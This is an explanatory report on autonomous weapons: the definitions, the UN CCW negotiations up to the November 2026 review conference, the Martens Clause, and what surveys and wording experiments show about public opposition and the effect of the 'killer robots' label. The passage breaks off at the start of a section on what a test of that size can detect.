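# How science fiction framing affects public and official support for rules on autonomous weapons

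## Autonomous weapons, the rules under discussion, and what framing means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Such weapons are popularly called "killer robots", and editors often illustrate news about them with the Terminator, the android assassin of James Cameron's 1984 film. Governments have been discussing since 2013 whether to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty. Supporters of a treaty point to polls in which most people say they oppose the weapons. Sceptics answer that these people may have the film in mind, and that opinions based on it are a poor guide to law. Judging the dispute requires some knowledge of the weapons and the proposed rules, and a clear idea of what it would mean for a name or a film to change someone's answer.

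### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on targeting, not on how intelligent the machine is or whether it can move by itself. The US Defense Department used the same criterion in a 2012 directive, and diplomats at the United Nations have provisionally adopted it too. *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, where "engage" means attack.

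One weapon that fits, the Harpy, has existed for decades. Made by Israel Aerospace Industries, it is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it attacks. Before launch, its crew sets the area to search and the kinds of radar to look for. The Harpy flies there and circles, for hours if necessary, while a sensor in its nose scans for radar signals. When a signal matches the stored list, the Harpy dives at the antenna and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the category of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or approves the dive. The sensor detects only radar signals, so it cannot distinguish an antenna in an empty field from one beside a school. The Harpy does all this without machine learning, and it looks like a small delta-winged aeroplane.

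A remote-controlled drone falls outside the definition. The crew of an American Reaper may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video, choose the target and fire the missile. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded. Israel's Gospel system, for example, proposes buildings to strike and leaves the approval to an officer. In practice, the distinction can be slight. The Harpy's manufacturer later produced the Harop, a related weapon with a camera and a data link that let an operator approve or call off the attack. An officer who approves a computer's list at a few seconds per target still counts as making a human decision under the definition, but exercises little judgement. Much of the argument about rules concerns cases like this.

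### Which rules are on the table

Few people want to outlaw everything the definition covers. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, also picks its own targets once the crew has switched it on, and hardly anybody objects to it. Most proposals therefore combine a ban on some autonomous weapons with limits on the rest. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For the rest, it recommended human supervision and limits on what kinds of target they attack, how long and over what area they operate, and their use near civilians. A Harpy might be allowed under such rules if its users confined it to a small area for a short time, well away from any town.

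Governments have also discussed a much weaker ban. A Reuters report in bdnews24 (2026) describes talks about prohibiting systems that do not comply with existing international law and regulating others. Weapons that cannot comply with that law are already unlawful, so such a ban would mostly restate it. People who tell a poll that they support "a ban" could have either version in mind.

Many of the proposals are based on what advocates call meaningful human control, the requirement that a person understand, supervise and answer for each use of force. Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out cases where an officer approves a list of targets without looking at it. The requirement also means that someone can be held legally responsible. How much control is enough remains contested, including whether a commander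 who launches a Harpy controls its attack by having chosen the search area. Some governments have resisted the wording itself. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account of an earlier round of talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the two governments objected to references to human control as a critical issue.

### The Geneva talks from 2013 to 2026

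The main forum for discussing rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

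Pressure for talks came largely from non-governmental organisations. In October 2012 Human Rights Watch and others founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), which they launched publicly in London in April 2013. The CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject in November 2013, and informal expert meetings began in 2014. The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may join, at a review conference in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest three-year round ended on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus (UN, 2026). That left the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

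Russia delayed the talks on the first day by objecting to the agenda, as Imogen Foulkes reported in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, while many other governments wanted a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of the protocol proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

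Under the mandate the conference adopted, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The legal news service Jurist, citing the draft final document, reported that the parties put off deciding the instrument's legal form until the drafting is over. It could be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and whether it will prohibit anything is also undecided.

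The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The earlier mandates partly support both views. In December 2021, the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that CCW (2025) repeats. The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 one, "elaborate", but what the group is asked to elaborate has become more definite over five years, from measures to elements to an instrument. The commitment to binding law has not changed.

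Press accounts differ on who was to blame for the weak result. Arab News and CNA both ran a story headlined *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but Arab News' summary blamed Russia's opposition, while CNA's blamed that of "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia". The detailed reports mostly support CNA's version. Russia's refusal was enough on the last night because of the consensus rule, but Løvold describes both governments gradually weakening the text, and the American delegation had arrived wanting a non-binding outcome. NPR counts Israel among the governments that had signalled reluctance beforehand. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) relays a longer list that two EU diplomats gave Politico, which includes Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. That list probably mixes outright opponents with governments that wanted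 a softer text. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of news coverage, cites a Reuters report in which Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the outcome was binding.

On the other side, the usual figure for states in favour of a binding treaty is 98, which comes from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own monitoring in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and being open to talks is a weaker commitment than wanting a treaty. Semblen also mentions a General Assembly vote the month before the conference, in which 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, five voted against and nine abstained. The opponents were few by any of these counts, but they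 included some of the countries best able to build the weapons.

Their stated objection was legal. Russia argued at the conference that existing international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already governs autonomous technologies. According to Jurist, most participating governments replied that those rules were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

### Why public opinion has a legal role

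Governments can consult or ignore public opinion on any treaty, but in the laws of war it has an additional, unusual standing because of the Martens Clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague peace conference, and later treaties have repeated it, including the CCW in its preamble. Under the clause, when no treaty covers a situation, custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants.

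Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. On a narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds governments where no treaty rule applies. On a broad reading, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends the public conscience. On a middle reading, public conscience helps interpret doubtful rules and is a reason to write new ones. No international court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone, so the broad reading remains an argument that advocates make.

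Human Rights Watch made the Martens Clause argument early, in *Losing Humanity*, a report it published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012. The report called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Most of it concerned whether a machine could tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and who would answer for its mistakes. The passage on the Martens Clause was short and fairly careful. *Losing Humanity* conceded that experts and lay people did not all agree, but argued that many found the idea of such weapons shocking and unacceptable, and that states should take that reaction into account when they review them.

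Once public revulsion counts as a legal argument, its origin matters. Poll answers that change with the picture printed next to the question are weak evidence of people's conscience. Answers that hold steady across different wordings and pictures are better evidence, though a large majority in a survey is not the same as a considered moral judgement. An opinion should not be dismissed just because a film influenced it. People learn about most wars they have not fought in through stories, and a fear that began in a cinema may be reasonable, so showing that a film influenced people does not establish that it misled them.

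### Framing, priming and the survey experiment

Framing means presenting an issue through words, images or comparisons that emphasize some of its features over others. For example, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, ask some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, about a quarter or fewer said yes when asked about "welfare", compared with more than 60% when asked about "assistance to the poor".

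A survey experiment randomly assigns each respondent to hear one of two wordings. The two groups therefore resemble each other in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a large gap in their answers must come from the wording. The gap shows how far the wording moved the average answer, but not which individuals changed their minds.

Priming is closely related to framing. The researcher brings an idea to mind before asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. For example, interviewers could ask everyone about "welfare" but first have half the sample read a news story about a family living in a car. Since everyone would get the same question, any difference would come from what people had just been thinking about. Similarly, a study of autonomous weapons could show half the sample a film still and then ask everyone the same question.

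In the welfare example, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may call different programmes to mind. If so, the two groups did not disagree, because they were answering questions about different things. Similarly, "killer robot" may suggest an android hunting people through a ruined city, while "autonomous weapon" may suggest something more like a Harpy, and a person could consistently want to ban one and keep the other. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every respondent the same definition first, but this makes the survey less realistic, since newspaper readers who see the phrase in a headline seldom get a definition with it.

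Science fiction framing means presenting autonomous weapons through a label, image or story from fiction about dangerous machines. People who complain about it or defend it are often talking about different things.

Framing sometimes means the label, such as the words "killer robots" in a headline, a campaign's name or a poll question. Labels are the easiest kind of framing to study, because a researcher can change one phrase and keep the rest of the survey the same.

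At other times they mean a particular image or reference, such as a photograph of the Terminator above an article or a speaker's mention of Skynet, the computer network that turns against humanity in the same films. Experiments can test these too, but they need more care because a picture of a metal skull with red eyes differs from a picture of a drone in several ways at once. The skull is fictional, human-shaped, and frightening. If support for a ban rises after people see it, the experimenter has to work out which of these differences caused the rise.

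The third and broadest meaning of framing is a lifetime of exposure to films, novels and games about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers cannot assign that exposure at random, so the best available method is to ask people what they have watched and compare their opinions. The comparison is weak because people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction differ from others in age, sex and interest in technology, and may well have held different views about weapons before they watched any.

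Long exposure to films also makes the simpler experiments harder to interpret. If a survey finds that "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons" produce the same answers, the reason may be that fiction doesn't affect opinion. It may also be that nearly everyone in both groups saw the films years ago and thinks of them at any mention of an armed machine, so another reminder adds nothing. Political scientists call this second problem pretreatment, meaning that the influence under study reached the comparison group before the experiment began. A null result for the label is therefore very little evidence about the effect of the films themselves.

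## What people in different countries tell pollsters

To tell whether a name or a film raises support for a ban, researchers need to know how many people would oppose autonomous weapons anyway. This baseline opposition is the share of people who say they are against the weapons after reading a definition, with no story about a particular battle. Pollsters have measured it since 2013. It is more than half in most countries, but it varies a good deal with the country, the year and the exact question.

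### The American survey of 2013

When Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that many people found autonomous weapons shocking, it offered only anecdotes. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, measured the reaction by adding questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, whom the company had matched to the population on age, sex, race, income, region, education and politics. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% of the whole sample opposed them strongly. 26% were in favour, only 10% strongly, and 18% were not sure. The survey also found that 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Replacing "weapons" with "robots" in the questions made almost no difference.

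Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She had sorted about 500 of the comments when she wrote *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* for openDemocracy. Opponents most often wrote that a machine cannot judge a situation as a person can. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or the chance of a malfunction, and a fair number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. The most common reason for supporting the weapons was to keep American troops out of danger.

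In 2014, as a consultant to Article 36, she took the results to the first expert meeting in Geneva. Her account in Good Authority lists "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" among the four most common themes in opponents' comments. Some opponents had more practical worries, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future American tyrant turning them on citizens. Only "a very small number" wrote about a robot uprising.

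Carpenter concluded that the opposition rested on moral argument and not on hype. The comments suggest that opponents weren't thinking only of the Terminator, since most of them could give a reason unrelated to fiction. The comments are weaker evidence of where the feeling came from. A person who wrote only "terrifying" may have been thinking of a film and seen no need to mention it, and people often don't know what formed their impressions. One respondent who was unsure about the weapons gave both a practical reason and a fictional one: "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life."

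That respondent was one of several undecided people whose comments leaned against the weapons, and Carpenter suspected that the 55% understated opposition. She may have been right about 2013, but people who say they need more information could also decide to support the weapons once they get it, and she described her sorting of the comments as preliminary.

### The Ipsos polls, 2017 to 2021

Ipsos, a French market research company, put a similar question to people in many of the world's largest countries. Its first poll, in January 2017, covered about two dozen countries and found 56% opposed, 24% not opposed and 19% unsure. Ipsos published those results in *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* without naming a client. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the next two polls, which surveyed 18,795 adults in 26 countries in late 2018 and 20,505 in 28 countries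 in the winter of 2020 to 2021.

The campaign kept its own slogan out of the question. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Unlike present-day drones, whose targets people choose, these systems would be "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human ...". Ipsos then asked respondents how they felt about the use of such systems in war.

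This definition is reasonable but leans slightly towards caution, because it mentions a UN review of moral implications but no possible benefit, such as fewer soldiers killed. It also doesn't specify the target. Both a Harpy diving at a radar and a machine that hunts people fit the description, so respondents had to decide for themselves which to picture.

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that in 2018, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 22% supported them and 17% were unsure. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, followed by South Korea and Hungary, both at 74%. India was the main exception, with 50% in favour and 37% against. Israelis were evenly split, with 41% on each side. In Brazil, 36% were in favour and 46% against, compared with 32% and 60% in China and 24% and 52% in the United States.

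Low opposition does not necessarily mean high support. In Japan, only 48% opposed the weapons, but just 14% supported them and 38% had no opinion. The differences between countries have no obvious explanation. A military threat may make people want the weapons in India and Israel, but South Koreans live next to North Korea and were among the most opposed. Americans were less opposed than average, which hints that Hollywood did not create the opposition. This evidence is weak, though, because American films are popular nearly everywhere and countries differ in many other ways.

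The 2020–21 round gave almost the same totals, 61% against and 21% in favour, although Human Rights Watch (2021) put opposition at 62%. India, at 56%, was again the only country with a majority in favour. Support was higher among men (26%) than women (17%), and opposition rose from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74.

Opposition changed greatly within individual countries, although the total stayed steady. The table gives the percentage opposed in each round. The 2017 figures are calculated from the changes Human Rights Watch listed when it announced the second poll, and the last column uses figures from Ipsos and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

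| Country | January 2017 | Late 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 57 | 78 | 73 |
| Sweden | 62 | 71 | 76 |
| Hungary | 61 | 74 | 70 |
| China | 36 | 60 | 53 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| United States | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| Israel | not polled | 41 | 53 |

Human Rights Watch took the rise between the first two polls as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening", but part of the rise may be an artefact. It reported that Ipsos had slightly revised the question and that the set of countries had changed. Ipsos later wrote that respondents in all three rounds saw the same question, so the revision may have been trivial. The 24-point jump in China in under two years is also far larger than chance differences between samples of 1,000 would produce. Either a great many Chinese people changed their minds about a subject few of them can have followed closely, or the sample or the wording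 changed in some way.

Ipsos also asked opponents what concerned them, letting them pick several reasons from a list. In 2018, 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Fewer were concerned about technical failures (45%), illegality (21%) or expense (10%). In 2020, the reasons ranked in the same order, with almost the same percentages. Answers varied by country. For example, 65% of Australian opponents worried about technical failures, compared with 17% of Turkish ones.

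The list did not include machines escaping control or turning on people. Anyone with that fear had to tick "technical failures", "something else" (chosen by 9% in 2018) or the option about crossing a moral line. The Ipsos polls are therefore little help in estimating how many opponents had science fiction in mind, and campaigners cannot use the 66% to show that few did.

People seem even more willing to back a treaty. In October 2019 YouGov polled people in ten European countries, from Ireland to Hungary, for the campaign. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that almost three in four respondents wanted their government to work for a treaty banning the weapons, and that none of the ten governments was then doing so. The question was easier to say yes to than the one Ipsos asked, since working for a treaty commits a country to very little until others sign.

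### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent survey, seems at first to contradict the evidence above. Ipsos questioned 9,000 internet users for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. The survey examined whether people judge military AI as a moral problem about machines that kill, as another use of AI, or as another instrument of military power.

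Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during a battle, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Each set runs from AI that advises people towards AI that acts by itself.

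The fully autonomous lethal system got the lowest average rating of the six uses in every country. The table compares it with two of the others. The last column gives the same people's average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

| Country | Satellite images | Air strike targets | Autonomous destruction | "Morally unacceptable" |
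|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 5.52 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 5.43 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 5.15 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.36 |

*Beyond Killer Robots* reports that only the British average for the autonomous system, 3.89, fell below the midpoint of the scale, which it wrongly gives as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so the claim about Britain holds. With the correct midpoint, the German, Finnish and American averages are close to neutral rather than clearly approving.

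British respondents were deeply divided about the autonomous system, so an average near 4 does not mean that most of them were lukewarm. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, was 1.94. It would have been 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. Americans (1.97) and Germans (1.91) were similarly divided. Opinion in China and Taiwan was more favourable and more uniform.

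Even so, only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI was between countries, rather than between people within them. Acceptance was again higher near a threat in some places but not in others. People in Taiwan, which faces China, were the most accepting of the autonomous system, while people in Finland, which has a long border with Russia, were among the least. Within Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI than others in their country.

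The researchers averaged each person's six ratings and ran a regression, which estimates the link between support and one attitude while holding the others equal. Belief in AI's benefits to society had by far the strongest link. A person one point higher on that seven-point scale was, on average, 0.45 points more supportive of military AI. The corresponding difference was 0.17 points for hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, and 0.10 points for perceived risks of AI, with people who saw more risk also being more supportive.

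Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had a coefficient of -0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers measured it by agreement with three statements: that no machine should take life-and-death decisions unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons break basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone can agree with all three and still welcome software that analyses satellite images, and five of the six uses did not involve a machine deciding on its own to kill. When the researchers analysed ratings of the autonomous lethal system alone, which they had not planned in advance, the coefficient was -0.13, compared with 0.53 for general belief in the benefits of AI, 0.15 for risks and 0.09 for hawkishness. Moral objection therefore predicted lower ratings of that weapon, but belief in AI's benefits was roughly four times as strong a predictor on a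 common scale.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. This goes further than their data, because they measured beliefs about whether AI would help the economy, governments, political parties and humanity, not experience with household gadgets. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that such beliefs cause support for military AI, since both could come from a broader trust in technology or authority. They cite an Estonian study, *Public perception of military AI in the context of techno-optimistic society* (Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner, 2025), among the work suggesting that general views of AI carry over to specific uses. Estonia runs much of its government online and borders Russia, so findings there may not hold in countries where people are warier of technology.

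The positive association with perceived risks surprised the researchers, who had registered the opposite prediction before collecting the data. One explanation they offer is a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous may also expect rivals to build military AI and conclude that their own side needs it too. Another is that people who rate the risks highly think AI is important, for good and ill, and want their armed forces to have important technologies. Familiarity with AI could have a similar effect if people who know more about it see more of both its benefits and its dangers. The survey data can't show which of these explanations is right.

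Some people may also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which pushes up the answers to unrelated questions together. The survey contains signs of this habit. In Taiwan, average agreement was high with two conflicting statements: 5.48 for the statement that military force is never justified, and 5.31 for the statement that Taiwan should do everything, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. If the habit was common, it would help explain the positive sign for risks, and it would also have hidden part of the real link between moral objection and rejecting the weapons.

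Americans largely agreed with one of the four risk statements, that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, which is a premise they could have taken from the Terminator films. Their average agreement was 5.59. Across the nine countries, however, people who worried more about AI were no less willing to let the military have it, which does not fit the view that fear of AI turns people against its military use.

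### American polls in 2025 and 2026

Most other recent figures come from the United States. Gallup polled 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In that poll, 48% opposed American development of autonomous weapons that use AI and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other countries developed them first. Our Today reported that in an August Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults (Ipsos, 2025), 48% were against the government ever using AI to pick targets for military strikes, 24% would allow it and 28% were not sure.

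That same summer, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of autonomous weapons, then asked their view. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the claim that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including the claim that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high. After considering both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. The result suggests that people can still support a ban after some exposure to the opposing case, although the order and strength of the arguments may have contributed to that support.

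Early in 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, brought the subject into the news. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

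Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% agreed that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured research without deployment and 13% opposed even the research. In March, the firm surveyed 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force.

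Few people will reject human judgement when a pollster offers it, so both figures probably overstate support for strict rules. An officer who approved a computer's list without checking it would still satisfy the wording of the ITIF question. The questions also omit the possible drawbacks of human control, for instance when missiles are arriving faster than a crew can react.

Other polls asked about the dispute itself. YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it liked. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 47% to 31%. These results mix opinions about weapons with opinions about surveillance, the rights of companies and the Trump administration, so they don't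 measure baseline opposition. In the Change Research poll, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans with Hegseth. Yet in ITIF's poll, 81% of each party agreed that a human should make the final decision on lethal force. Americans can evidently agree on a principle and still side with their parties once a politician they like or dislike takes a position on it.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

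In 2018, 72% of Germans told Ipsos that they opposed autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Germans on average rated an autonomous lethal system slightly above neutral. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the two surveys and may have changed some minds. But much of the contrast must come from differences between the questions, because the 2026 respondents also agreed, with an average of 5.65 out of 7, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

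Ipsos asked whether people supported or opposed the use of a whole class of weapons in war. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate a particular system was, from a set of six that included one for finding evacuation routes. A person may think a weapon is appropriate for its task and still wish that nobody had it. Ratings on a scale also record partial acceptance, which a choice between supporting and opposing does not.

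The system the researchers described was also about as acceptable as a lethal autonomous weapon can be. It was a defensive battlefield system that destroyed "enemy units", so the description ruled out harm to civilians. It resembles the Phalanx gun on a warship more than a machine sent to hunt people in a city. The researchers acknowledge this, and expect that moral objections would have counted for more if they had described an offensive weapon. Both surveys may be accurate. Many people dislike autonomous weapons in general but will tolerate a defensive one, a position close to what the ICRC and others have proposed as law.

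Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. Gallup found that 39% of Americans favoured developing the weapons. Morning Consult, which offered "research but do not deploy" as a middle option, found that only 21% favoured deploying them. Some of the people who told Gallup they favoured development may have wanted only research.

Many of these opinions are also weakly held. In the nine-country survey, 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The share who chose it ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, which also had the most undecided respondents in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, at 30%. Those who rated nothing tended to have stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy, so averages that exclude them probably overstate public acceptance somewhat. In ITIF's survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute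 while it was in the headlines. People who know so little about a subject are likely to rely on cues in the question, and a label or a picture could influence them as easily as a definition. Weakly held opinions could help explain the 24-point jump in China.

Most of these surveys sampled people who had joined online panels. Ipsos' 2018 poll left out everyone over 64. Since opposition rose with age in its samples, the level among all adults may have been a little higher than the poll found. Jungherr and colleagues found that older people were slightly more supportive of military AI, but only after controlling for their views on AI's benefits and the use of force. The age gap in the Ipsos polls could therefore reflect younger people's greater enthusiasm for AI. Ipsos warns that its samples in China, Brazil, India and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general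 population. India was the only country in the 2020–21 poll where a majority favoured autonomous weapons, and its sample was about 500 such people.

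## Whether the words "killer robots" change people's answers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew complaints about its name before it launched. In the spring of 2013 Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics" and called the killer robots meme central to its campaign. If he was right, the phrase "killer robot" frightens people into backing a ban they would have questioned or ignored had they read about an "autonomous weapon" instead. Other people worried that the name would lose the campaign support. A reader who commented on Carpenter's work at Duck of Minerva called the phrase comic-book language that would remind people of the Terminator and help opponents of a ban belittle a serious subject.

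Both predictions could be right, about different people. Suppose the name "killer robots" frightens one person in ten into opposing the weapons and leads another one in ten, who would otherwise have opposed them, to dismiss the issue. A poll that used this name for half its sample and a different name for the other half would find the same level of opposition in both, even though the name affects a fifth of people. Asking about opposition also wouldn't fully address the worry about ridicule, because someone can tell a pollster that they oppose killer robots and still think them a silly subject for a treaty conference.

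### The 2013 wording test

Carpenter planned her YouGov survey, which found 55% opposed, with both predictions in mind, and she built a survey experiment into it. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the questions in full.

All 1,000 respondents first read that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing "robotic weapons that can independently make targeting and firing decisions" with no human in the loop. Half then said how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" in war. The other half answered the same question about completely autonomous "lethal robots", a phrase Carpenter chose to suggest soldiers that act for themselves rather than pieces of equipment.

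The second question described non-profit organisations that wanted a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life". The first group read that these organisations had launched "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", while the second group read that they had launched "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Both groups then said whether they supported or opposed such a campaign.

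Carpenter found almost no difference on either question, and the small differences were within the survey's margin of error, which YouGov put at 3.6 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to the weapons hardly changed either. The result for the campaign question is a little surprising, because 28% of the whole sample weren't sure what they thought of the campaign and only 19% were against it, so a frightening or ridiculous name could have swayed many people.

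In *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a press release from her university, Carpenter concluded that people are afraid of taking humans out of the loop and not just of the label. Her experiment supports only the claim about the label. Her evidence that people fear taking humans out of the loop is the comments they wrote. Both versions of the weapons question mentioned the absence of a human, so she could not compare people who had read about it with people who hadn't.

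The two versions of the question about the weapons were also more alike than the press release suggests. One used "lethal robots" and the other "robotic weapons", so both mentioned robots and made clear that they were armed. The randomized contrast that the release describes, between "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons", appeared only in the second question, about the campaign. Carpenter therefore never measured what people thought of the weapons when they were called killer robots. The campaign question also changed two things at once, since only one version contained the word "ban". Someone who disliked bans but was alarmed by killer robots would have had reasons to react to both versions.

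In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar and the roboticist AJung Moon make a similar criticism of a survey they otherwise consider well designed. They point out that "killer" is part of an organisation's longer name, where respondents can easily overlook it. They add that "lethal" often has no emotional charge, as when a doctor speaks of a lethal dose. They don't find it very surprising that such mild changes had no effect.

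Millar and Moon also point out that people readily treat robots as if they were alive, and that a few words of introduction can strengthen this tendency. Neither McNeal nor the worried reader considered this reaction. Millar and Moon describe an experiment by Kate Darling in which people watched a small bug-like robot move about and then had to crush it with a mallet. Some had first heard a story about it, for example that it had a name, lived in the lab and liked to play. They hesitated significantly longer than people who had heard nothing. Millar and Moon infer that a survey question which presents a weapon as a guardian or protector could make people sympathetic to it. "Lethal robots", which Carpenter meant to suggest soldiers, might have made a few respondents sympathetic while alarming others. But the respondents in 2013 read only one altered phrase, whereas Darling's participants heard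 a whole story about a harmless machine in front of them.

Another difficulty is that the people who read about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had just answered a question about lethal robots. If the two groups had differed on the second question, Carpenter could not have told whether the campaign's name or the earlier phrase was responsible. This matters less because the groups didn't differ, so even the two phrases together had no visible effect on people's answers.

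### What a test of this size can detect

A difference within the margin of error can mean that the label has no effect, or that its effect is too small for this survey to detect. The smallest effect the survey can detect depends on the number of people in each group.

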